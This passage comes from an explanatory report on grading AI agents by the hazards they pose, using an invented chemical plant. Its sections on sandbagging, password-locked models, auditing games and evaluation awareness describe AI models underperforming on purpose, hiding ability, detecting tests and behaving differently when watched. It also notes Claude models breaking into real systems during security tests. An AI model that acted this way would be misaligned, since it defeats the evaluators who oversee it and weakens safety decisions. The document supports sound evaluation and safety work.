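| Evidence the engineers rely on | Clean runs needed |
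|---|---|
| Tests of the agent alone | 1.3 billion |
| Tests of the agent, plus a relief valve that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| The same, with tests only near the pressure limit | 13,000 |

Each reduction depends on a claim that could be wrong. If the relief valve is too small, as it was in the earlier example, the second row is worthless. If the agent can also cause a burst by raising the pressure quickly from a low level, the third row is worthless too.

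Weighting mistakes by severity saves more effort. A setting that only wastes steam might be acceptable once a week, or once in 840 proposals, and about 2,500 clean runs would be enough to show that the mistake is that rare. If the engineers required the same evidence for every mistake, they would test either far too much for wasted steam or far too little for a burst. An overall success rate does not show this difference in severity.

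Simulation also makes large numbers of runs practical. The plant's operators would take 30 years to receive 1.3 million real proposals, but a hundred copies of the agent, each taking 30 seconds per proposal, could produce that many on a simulator in under five days. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach even the aviation target in 1.3 years for a system that takes one input a day, if each test lasted a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls and similar systems take ten or more inputs a second. An agent that makes five decisions an hour is much closer to the system with one input a day.

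Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides whether an answer is right. If a plant's engineers are only 95% sure that their simulator handles high pressure correctly, no number of simulated runs can make them more than 95% sure of the result.

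Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their 1993 paper. It set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, although other authors often cite it for one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence the team needs, all of which change over time.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is a fair criticism of MIL-STD-882E, which replaces the probability of software failure with a control category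 for every function, including slow ones that a team could test a million times in a week.

The 1993 argument still holds for the most demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini advised using such systems while openly admitting that confidence in them is limited, accepting a less strict target at least early in their working lives, or not using them. They considered choosing a looser target a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and objected to engineers stretching the technical evidence to avoid that decision.

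### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A count of clean runs does not take near misses into account. If the agent nearly made a dangerous proposal in ten runs and came nowhere close in the other 2,990, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous proposals is still 0.1%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method that does use this information.

A language model's answers vary, so the same query may produce a bad answer on one attempt and a good one on the next. For each query in a test set, testers can estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour by asking the same question many times. If they are looking for one specific answer and have access to the model's output probabilities, they can calculate how likely the model is to produce that answer, even if it never appears in the test.

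Most queries are very unlikely to cause trouble, but a few are much more likely to, and the worst query in a larger set is usually worse. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries. They fit a curve to the worst queries in a small sample and extend it to the number expected in real use. The method uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

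An example with invented numbers shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the worst of 100 simulated situations has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous proposal, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. In the kind of curve that Jones and colleagues fit, it would keep shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase:

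| Situations | Chance of a dangerous proposal in the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 |

Engineers who ran each of the first 1,000 situations once would almost certainly see no failures. They could tell only from the probabilities of failure that a million situations are likely to include some in which the agent fails often.

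Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened on larger sets of queries. Their method could predict whether behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or taking power-seeking actions would emerge in up to a thousand times as many queries as in the original test. For the valve agent, a test of 3,000 situations might therefore support a forecast for 3 million, about 70 years of proposals, but it would not support one for a billion.

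The method assumes that queries in real use come from the same mix as those in the test, so the forecast no longer applies if the plant starts making a different chemical. It also assumes that the worst cases continue the pattern of the nearly-worst ones. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too. However, Jones and colleagues could at least check their forecasts at the larger scale, which nobody can do for a system that should fail only once in a million years.

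Some failures leave no sign in smaller samples. An agent might behave perfectly unless a sensor sends one particular error code, in which case it opens the valve fully. If the test doesn't include that code, the worst situations in the sample will be unrelated to the failure, and the curve will not reflect it. A forecast of trouble is therefore a good reason to give an agent a stricter grade, but a reassuring forecast is a weaker reason to give it a milder one.

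The plant may have an even simpler source of near misses. Its simulator calculates the peak pressure after each proposal, so the engineers can record how close each run came to the vessel's safe limit of 18 bar and apply the same kind of statistics to the highest peaks. They wouldn't need the model's output probabilities, which a customer may not be able to see.

### The minimum evidence for a grade

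A team that wants to base a grade on behaviour should be able to produce at least the following:

- A description of the graded unit that names the model version, the surrounding software, every permission, what people do and which hazard the grade covers.
- A definition of failure for that hazard and the highest acceptable failure rate, both written before testing and derived from the severity of the mishap.
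- The number of runs, the number of different scenarios and the number of failures, with an upper bound on the failure rate.
- An account of where the scenarios came from, how closely they match real use and how many of them come near the dangerous limit.
- The share of planted failures that the scoring method caught, and the evidence that the simulator is accurate where it matters.
- Some reason to believe that the agent did its best in ability tests and behaved in the other tests as it would at work.
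- Separate evidence for each barrier that the team counts on, including how often operators stop a wrong proposal, and for any claim that two barriers fail independently.
- For any forecast beyond the number of runs tested, the assumptions behind it and a comparison with results from a larger sample.
- A log from actual use that includes every action, every human intervention and what the intervention prevented, along with a list of changes to the unit since the tests.

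## How does a gap between tested and real ability undermine the grade?

An inspector who graded the plant's office agent by its connections would have to assume it could do anything a command line and the internet allow. Suppose the managers want a milder grade and hire security testers, who build a copy of the plant's network and tell the agent to reach the reactor's controls from an office computer. The agent fails all 20 attempts, and the managers conclude it can't reach the controls.

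One success proves that an agent can do a task, but an agent that fails twenty times may still be able to do it with different instructions, different tools or more time. Tests therefore give only a lower bound on its ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brings out and the ability someone could bring out.

The gap does the most damage when a team uses a test to justify a milder grade. If the agent had reached the controls, the plant would have had good reason to make the grade stricter, even with a crude test, because a better test would only have made the agent look more capable. But the case for a milder grade depends on the agent failing, and agents fail more often in crude tests. Crude tests are also cheaper, so a team that wants a milder grade has two reasons to test badly.

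Tests can miss some of an agent's ability for several reasons. The testers may give the agent poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Someone may improve the agent after the test without retraining its model. The agent may underperform because it recognises the test, or for some other reason. More effort will usually fix a poor set-up, but it helps much less when the agent behaves differently under test.

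### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of reaching the controls each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

A test with one attempt per task would score this agent at 10%, but it could make dozens of attempts if left running overnight. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would probably fail all 20 of the managers' tests, yet it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

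The attempts may not be independent. A score of 10% could also mean that the agent always gets through one in ten kinds of network and never gets through the others. More attempts at the same network would then make no difference. Testers can check whether this is the case by repeating each task many times instead of trying it once.

Someone or something also has to recognise a success. That is easy here, because the controls reply to anyone who reaches them. But if the agent wrote ten plans for running the reactor and had no way to judge them, it would do no better than if it had written one. A simulator would make the agent more capable by letting it try all ten and keep the best, even though the simulator does none of the planning.

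The plant can also limit the number of attempts. If the network locks the agent out after three failures, the agent's chance of getting through falls from 65% to 27%. The grade can reflect that lower chance only while the lock works and the agent can't reset it.

### Tests without the basic techniques

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With best-of-N, it makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best, much as in the calculation above. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

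Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the same lapse as a missed chance to elicit "slightly better model performance". A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team put it more bluntly in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's post about the new policy, saying there had been "significant under-elicitation". The commenter added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over.

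"Slightly" and "significant" are hard to reconcile. The comment is still the most useful account because it separates how much ability the tests missed from whether that ability could have changed the decision. A model may improve a lot with better prompting and still remain far from a threshold.

### Improvements after the test, and the margin for them

A team can test an agent well and still underestimate what it will be able to do a year later. The plant might give the office agent a better network scanner, or the supplier might release software that divides a job among several copies of the agent. Either change would let the agent do more with the same model. If the plant makes such a change itself, it has a new graded unit and should test again. But an employee may paste in a better prompt without telling anyone, and an agent with a command line and internet access can install a tool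 for itself.

Nobody can test an agent with a tool that doesn't exist yet, so the team needs a safety margin, a test result better than the grade strictly requires. Suppose the agent can make 20 attempts a night, and the plant will accept at most a 10% chance that it reaches the copied controls in that time. Its chance of success per attempt must then be no more than about 0.5%. If the engineers think that better tools and prompts could make it five times as successful, they should require a chance of no more than 0.1% in the test. By the rule for clean records, the managers would then need about 3,000 attempts without a success, instead of 20.

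The factor of five is the weak point because a team can base it on how much similar agents improved in the year after their release, but the next improvement may be larger. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, the company reported that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this margin. It couldn't confidently predict the effects of such an increase with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while ability was rising smoothly with scale.

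A margin also works only if the test score has some stable relation to what the agent can do. If the agent is underperforming on purpose, it could score almost anything, and no multiple of the score would be safe.

### Unlocking models with a hidden ability

Sandbagging means concealing ability in a test, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars hid high emissions from inspectors. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had found by December 2025 that AI models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously. So researchers who want to know whether testers would catch sandbagging build models that are designed to underperform.

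In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The most effective method was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of good answers. For tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.

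The examples had to be good, because when they came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its real ability, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened a test in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. The need for good examples would be a more serious problem for abilities that no person has, because nobody could write them.

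Testers who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, and can then use reinforcement learning to reward the model when it produces one. This often worked too, but it did worse on maths problems, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities mostly through a little extra training, which may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

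Hofstätter and colleagues built a stronger lock for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) using circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the locked models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it works, did not. Only fine-tuning recovered these models' ability to write code.

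*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a newer method that begins by supplying the first words of the model's answer. This step alone recovers part of the withheld ability and needs no examples or training, so testers could try it where they can't fine-tune.

All these results depend on how well the researchers hid the ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a method unlocks a model, this may show only that the lock was weak. The plant's testers therefore have good reason to try fine-tuning the office agent, but much less reason to conclude from a failed attempt that nothing is hidden.

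### Five models and a team of auditors

The researchers in the password experiments knew which models were locked, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute had prepared the models.

Two of the five models performed below their real ability. Cedar was a large Llama model that imitated a much smaller one on most tasks unless its prompt began with a password. Oak did badly only on computer-security challenges, and only when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally. The other three models didn't underperform, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

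In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, which was not one of them, as "the only model that should be deployed". One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team had received as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

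In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team identified it and cleared one of the honest models. But the team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security challenges and became less suspicious of Oak, so it finished with two right out of five. Later analysis showed that training on one such answer would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

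A single example of the task itself recovered the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models. Examples from other tasks worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak, which sandbagged selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing, presumably because neither was refusing. Prompting was unreliable because honest models sometimes gained more from it than Cedar did.

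The blue team found it hard to use this success to show that a model was hiding ability, because honest models improved too. One of them gained 10 points on difficult science questions after seeing one example. An engineer grading an agent can use the higher score without deciding whether the agent was hiding anything, because the grade depends on what the agent can do.

But that score may be too high. Oak gained about 35 points from the example but only 13 from its own password, so fine-tuning probably did more than remove the lock. At noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. An overestimate is the safer mistake if the ability is dangerous, but a plant that always accepted the highest figure would restrict many harmless agents.

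Taylor and colleagues warn that their results come from one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game. Ability locked behind a password may also be easier to recover than ability that a model hides by reasoning about its situation.

For the plant, the practical limits of fine-tuning matter just as much. A customer may not have permission to train the supplier's model, and security experts can demonstrate only the ways through the network that they have thought of. Fine-tuning closes much of the gap that comes from hidden ability, but, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, it can't measure what the agent will later gain from new tools or better software around the model.

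### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Someone else chose the trigger for Cedar and Oak. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would have to work out when it was being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which.

Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The scores depend partly on which model's transcripts represent real use. Models from all three companies rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than the rest, and the choice of transcripts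 could change the ranking.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but one that hides its ability might also hide that it has detected a test.

Testers can't reliably detect evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, because a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no hint of evaluation awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers would. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle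 the matter either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) argues that a model's later answer doesn't reveal what it recognised while it was working.

The internal signal may not mean that a model knows it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such signals mostly respond to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A model could recognise that layout without concluding anything about who will read the answer. Still, the problem is unlikely to go away, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

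### Why propensity is a different problem

Extra help or pressure can improve an ability test, but it can spoil a propensity test, which should reflect the agent's ordinary work. If a tester tells the valve agent to raise output above all else and it proposes a dangerous setting, the engineers have learned how the agent behaves under that instruction. It might never propose that setting under the operators' ordinary instructions.

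Some abilities protect the plant, such as noticing that a sensor has failed. A best-effort score is the wrong measure for these abilities, because an agent that spots every failed sensor when testers tell it to check may spot only half when nobody tells it to.

The test itself can also change how an agent behaves. An agent may act more carefully because it thinks someone is watching, or less carefully because it thinks the situation isn't real. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes both patterns. What a model thinks is being tested also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

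Several experiments have changed models' beliefs about whether they were being tested to see whether their behaviour changed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. The bias fell sharply when the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, removed test awareness from models and saw misbehaviour rise.

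Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal signals linked to tests. According to a passage from the model's system card (its published safety report) quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one of the signals moderately raised misaligned behaviour, to above the normal rate of Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

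However, a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. Most models may therefore behave in tests much as they do elsewhere. That is reassuring for common behaviour, but a 1% gap would be far too large for the valve agent, which in the earlier example was allowed only one dangerous proposal in 438,000.

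### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make a test harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company. They copied Claude Code's tools and message patterns, and had another model play the user and supply the tools' output.

The imitation worked well on ordinary coding tasks. When the researchers showed models a real session next to a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But every model they questioned judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

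None of the four models in the study sabotaged anything. Souly and colleagues call this initial evidence and acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Adding more runs of the same kind to a propensity test can't rule that out, because every run would give the model the same reason to behave.

Souly and colleagues also argue that a test can still be reliable when the model suspects it is being tested. A high-stakes task may look like a test because models seldom do such work. A model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide.

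The argument applies to the valve agent when the pressure nears 18 bar. Real reactors seldom reach that pressure, so the agent might suspect a simulation. If it would also suspect one in a real emergency, the engineers can trust the test, but they have found a new hazard because the agent may treat a real emergency as an exercise. Claude models were in a similar position when they broke into real systems during security tests whose instructions described a simulation.

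### Evidence from real work and from inside the model

Records of real use show what the agent did when it had no particular reason to suspect a test, such as on an ordinary night shift at the plant. They are the best evidence of typical conduct but a poor guide to ability, because the office agent may never have had a reason to try the reactor's controls. They also become available only after the agent has started work, and contain few or no examples of the emergencies that matter most.

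A compromise is to replay real situations. The engineers take a log from a past shift, remove the agent's last proposal and ask the agent, or a newer version of it, to propose a setting again. The readings are real, but no valve moves. Li and colleagues tested a similar method on conversations and found that, even after they had replaced the last nine messages, models rated the conversations differently depending on which company's model had written the original. The plant should therefore replay logs from the agent it is grading, or at least from a model of the same family.

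Internal evidence can show that an agent's good test result depended on recognising the test, which conduct alone can't show. This is the case if the agent behaves well in a test but starts to misbehave when researchers suppress its internal signal for tests. Deleting the agent's remarks about the test is not a substitute for suppressing that signal. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add optional labels to their code more often in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned the test, and a gap of 7% in its use of the labels remained. In a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

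But internal evidence is hard to interpret. In the auditing game, the blue team's deception detectors responded correctly to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to use the result. The same detectors also reacted to an honest model's double negatives. If suppressing a signal changes nothing, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong one. Internal evidence is therefore better at discrediting a clean test result than at confirming it. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which suppliers of commercial models may not give their customers.

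Outside testers can help with a different weakness: the people who run the tests may want a particular answer. They may also know elicitation techniques that the company's staff left out. But they can't make up for missing access, and even with the models' full weights, the blue team got three out of five wrong.

Outside evaluators can refuse to certify a result they don't believe. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which one declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A plant that received this reply would have no grounds for a milder grade, even if the model had passed every test.

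## How can an agent's influence over a hazardous outcome be measured?

Tests of ability and propensity tell the plant's engineers what the valve agent is likely to propose. What then happens to the reactor depends on the operators, the relief valve and the shutdown circuit. To take these into account, the engineers can measure the agent's counterfactual influence, which is how much the probability of a mishap changes when a stated alternative replaces the agent's action:

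influence = P(mishap | the agent's action) − P(mishap | the stated alternative)

An influence of 0 means the mishap is equally likely with the agent's action or the alternative. An influence of 1 means the mishap is certain with the agent's action and impossible with the alternative. A negative influence means the agent's action makes the mishap less likely.

The engineers can't estimate these probabilities from the plant's logs alone, because the agent may make most of its dangerous proposals when a sensor has failed, and operators may also make most of their own mistakes then. To separate the agent's influence from the operators' own mistakes, the engineers have to choose the agent's proposals themselves and decide at random which situations include one.

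### A trial with planted errors

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The engineers put operators in front of a simulator and give them 400 situations in which one particular valve setting would be dangerous. In 200 of these, chosen at random, the agent proposes the dangerous setting, and the operators let 164 of the proposals through. In the other 200 there is no proposal, and the operators choose the dangerous setting themselves 4 times:

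influence = 164/200 − 4/200 = 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80

With this many trials, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06. The measured outcome is a dangerous setting reaching the valve, one step short of a burst vessel.

Suppose the agent makes 5 dangerous proposals a year in real work. The design documents assume that operators catch 99% of them. The table compares that assumption with the trial results, and adds a relief valve that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

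| | Operators as designed | Operators as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals stopped | 99% | 18% |
| Dangerous settings carried out per year | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| Expected time between burst vessels | 20,000 years | About 240 years |

The target for the plant in the earlier example is no more than one burst in 10,000 years. Its calculated burst rate meets that target, but its actual rate is much higher. The agent's influence over the burst is 0.80 × 0.001, or 0.0008, because the relief valve prevents a burst in nearly all cases where the operators approve a dangerous setting. If the valve proved too small, that figure would rise to 0.80.

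A trial like this probably overstates how many dangerous proposals operators catch. Operators who meet one in every second situation will soon start looking for them, whereas at work they would see 5 among 43,800 proposals a year. If the engineers planted an error in one proposal out of 50, they would need 10,000 proposals, or about 12 weeks of shifts, to collect 200 errors, and operators would still see dangerous proposals about 175 times as often as usual. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, similarly warns that people's response to a decision aid may change outside the experiment, for example if its false alarms become more frequent. The study recommends recording what the algorithm recommended and how advisers interpreted it, as well as the final result.

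Operators, like the agent, may behave differently in a test. They may be careless because a mistake in a simulator can't cause a real accident, or unusually careful because their managers are watching. The engineers could check for this by comparing how operators behave in the simulator and at the reactor. If operators spend eight seconds on each proposal in the simulator but only two at the reactor, the trial is poor evidence of what would happen at the reactor.

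A more realistic method is to plant incorrect settings during ordinary shifts and have a separate interlock block each one before it reaches the valve. The engineers would first have to show that the interlock works, because if it failed, the test could cause a real accident.

### Compared with what?

The alternative in the formula matters as much as the agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the engineers study upsets (moments when the pressure starts to rise unexpectedly) and find that the pressure passes the safe limit in 3% of them when the agent is in use.

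| Alternative to the agent | Chance of passing the limit | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, and nobody adjusts the valve | 30% | −27 points |
| An experienced operator working alone | 5% | −2 points |
| The plant's previous controller | 2% | +1 point |
| A safe default that closes the feed valve | 0.1% | +2.9 points |

The agent reduces the risk under the first two comparisons and increases it under the last two. A team should have to name its baseline before the trial, because otherwise it could see the results and then choose the baseline that gives a mild grade.

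Managers deciding whether to buy the agent should compare it with the controller it would replace. For a grade, the safe default is usually the better baseline, because that comparison shows what the plant would gain by blocking the agent's action. A large negative number shouldn't earn a mild grade. If the agent prevents 27 accidents in every 100 upsets, the plant relies on it heavily, and someone needs to find out what happens when it stops working.

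"No agent" is also less stable than it sounds, because people who work with an agent may change how they work without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which the valve trial can illustrate if the engineers also test operators who have never used the agent:

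| Operators' experience of the agent | Dangerous setting carried out without a proposal | Dangerous setting carried out with a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40% |
| Six months | 10% | 82% |

The immediate effect is the change when operators first see the agent's proposals, here 40 − 2 = 38 points. The habituation effect is the further change that comes with repeated use, 82 − 40 = 42 points. Together they make up the global effect of 80 points, which compares constant use with no use. The skilling effect compares operators who have just lost the agent with those who never had it. Here it is 10 − 2 = 8 points, which means the operators have become worse at the job.

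A trial on the agent's first day would therefore measure less than half of its eventual influence. A trial that switched the agent on and off for experienced operators would measure 82 − 10 = 72 points, but would not measure the damage to their skills. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the algorithm throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial.

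### Did the proposal cause the accident?

After an accident, an investigator wants to know whether the agent's proposal caused that particular event. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study three quantities that Pearl had defined for such questions. Applied to the valve, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** the agent proposed the dangerous setting and an operator carried it out. How likely is it that the operator would not have done so without the proposal?
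- **Probability of sufficiency:** the agent proposed nothing and the operator chose a safe setting. How likely is it that a dangerous proposal would have changed that?
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** how likely is it that the operator would carry out the dangerous setting with the proposal and not without it?

Let *a* be the rate at which operators carry out the dangerous setting with a proposal (0.82) and *b* the rate without one (0.02). Under two assumptions, Tian and Pearl's formulas give:

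- necessity = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a* = 0.80 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.98
- sufficiency = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) = 0.80 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.82
- necessity and sufficiency = *a* − *b* = 0.80

One assumption is that nothing else affects both the proposal and the outcome, which random assignment ensures. The other is monotonicity, which here means that a dangerous proposal never stops an operator from choosing the dangerous setting. This could be false, because an operator who was drifting towards 17 bar might be startled when the agent proposes it, check the gauge and choose a safer setting.

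Without monotonicity, the trial can only give a range for each quantity. The ranges here are narrow, at 0.98 to 1 for necessity, 0.82 to 0.84 for sufficiency, and 0.80 to 0.82 for both together, but they can be much wider. If operators applied the dangerous setting half the time with a proposal and 40% of the time without one, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0.2 to 1. Extra knowledge of how the causes connect can narrow such ranges, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

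The probability of necessity is useful to an investigator but would be a bad basis for a grade. Suppose operators at another plant let through only 1% of dangerous proposals and choose the dangerous setting unprompted 0.02% of the time. The probability of necessity is still 0.98, because almost every dangerous setting that gets through comes from the agent. But the agent's influence, which the grade should reflect, is only 0.0098.

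A randomised trial may still give the wrong answer about a real accident. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 assigned no drug. From these rates, the usual formula gives a probability of only 0.125 that the drug caused a given user's death. In records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

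Combining the two sets of data changes the answer. The experiment shows that 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 non-users who died already make up 14 in 1,000 of all the patients in the records. Barring sampling error, then, none of the users would have died without the drug, so it caused both deaths among them.

Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to illustrate the problem, but a plant could face it too. Its trial covers situations that the engineers picked, while real accidents happen in situations where the agent made a dangerous proposal on its own, so an investigator should use the incident log together with the trial. Tian and Pearl also require the process under study to stay constant, which they consider reasonable for physical devices but less so for economic systems, where people respond to one another. The plant's operators learn as they go, so they are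 more like the people in an economic system than like a physical device.

### How nuclear plants rank their equipment

Reliability engineers have long used similar comparisons for pumps and valves. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined a set of them for the US nuclear regulator. Three are common:

- **Birnbaum importance** is the risk when a component has failed minus the risk when it works.
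- **Risk achievement worth** is the risk when the component has failed divided by the present risk. A value of 2 means that losing the component doubles the risk.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the present risk that comes from accidents in which the component's failure plays a part.

Birnbaum importance is counterfactual influence with a working component as the baseline. It doesn't depend on how often the component fails, so engineers can use it for a learned agent whose failure rate they don't know. But they have to decide what counts as failure. A pump usually fails by stopping or by not starting, while the valve agent could stop, propose the worst possible setting, or make a series of proposals that are dangerous only together.

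American nuclear plants use these measures to decide how strictly to treat their equipment. Under a federal rule of 2004, 10 CFR 50.69, the operator of a plant may re-sort equipment that its design has already classed as safety-related or not. The text in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the government's online code of regulations, sets out four classes:

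| Class by design | Function significant for safety | Function of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

The plant must have a peer-reviewed model of its own accident risks and must sort whole systems, so that it can't pick convenient parts. A panel of experts classifies the equipment. The plant must keep several layers of defence, show that any increase in risk is small, and review the results at least once every two refuelling outages. Equipment in the two low classes is exempt from some of the special requirements, though the plant must still have reasonable confidence that RISC-3 equipment will work.

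The nuclear industry's method comes from a draft guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which makes a component a candidate for the significant classes if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. For failures that disable several components at once, the limit on risk achievement worth is 20. NEI's example shows why the separate limit is useful. Losing valve A alone multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, below the limit of 2, because valves B and C can do its job. Losing all three from a common cause multiplies it by 54.

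Helander (2024), in *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries*, gives results from one American plant, leaving out parts that the plant couldn't yet classify:

| System | Safety-related parts found to be of low significance | Other parts found to be significant |
|---|---|---|
| Residual heat removal | 1,405 of 3,082 (46%) | 27 of 1,377 (2%) |
| Main steam | 948 of 1,763 (54%) | 294 of 3,088 (10%) |
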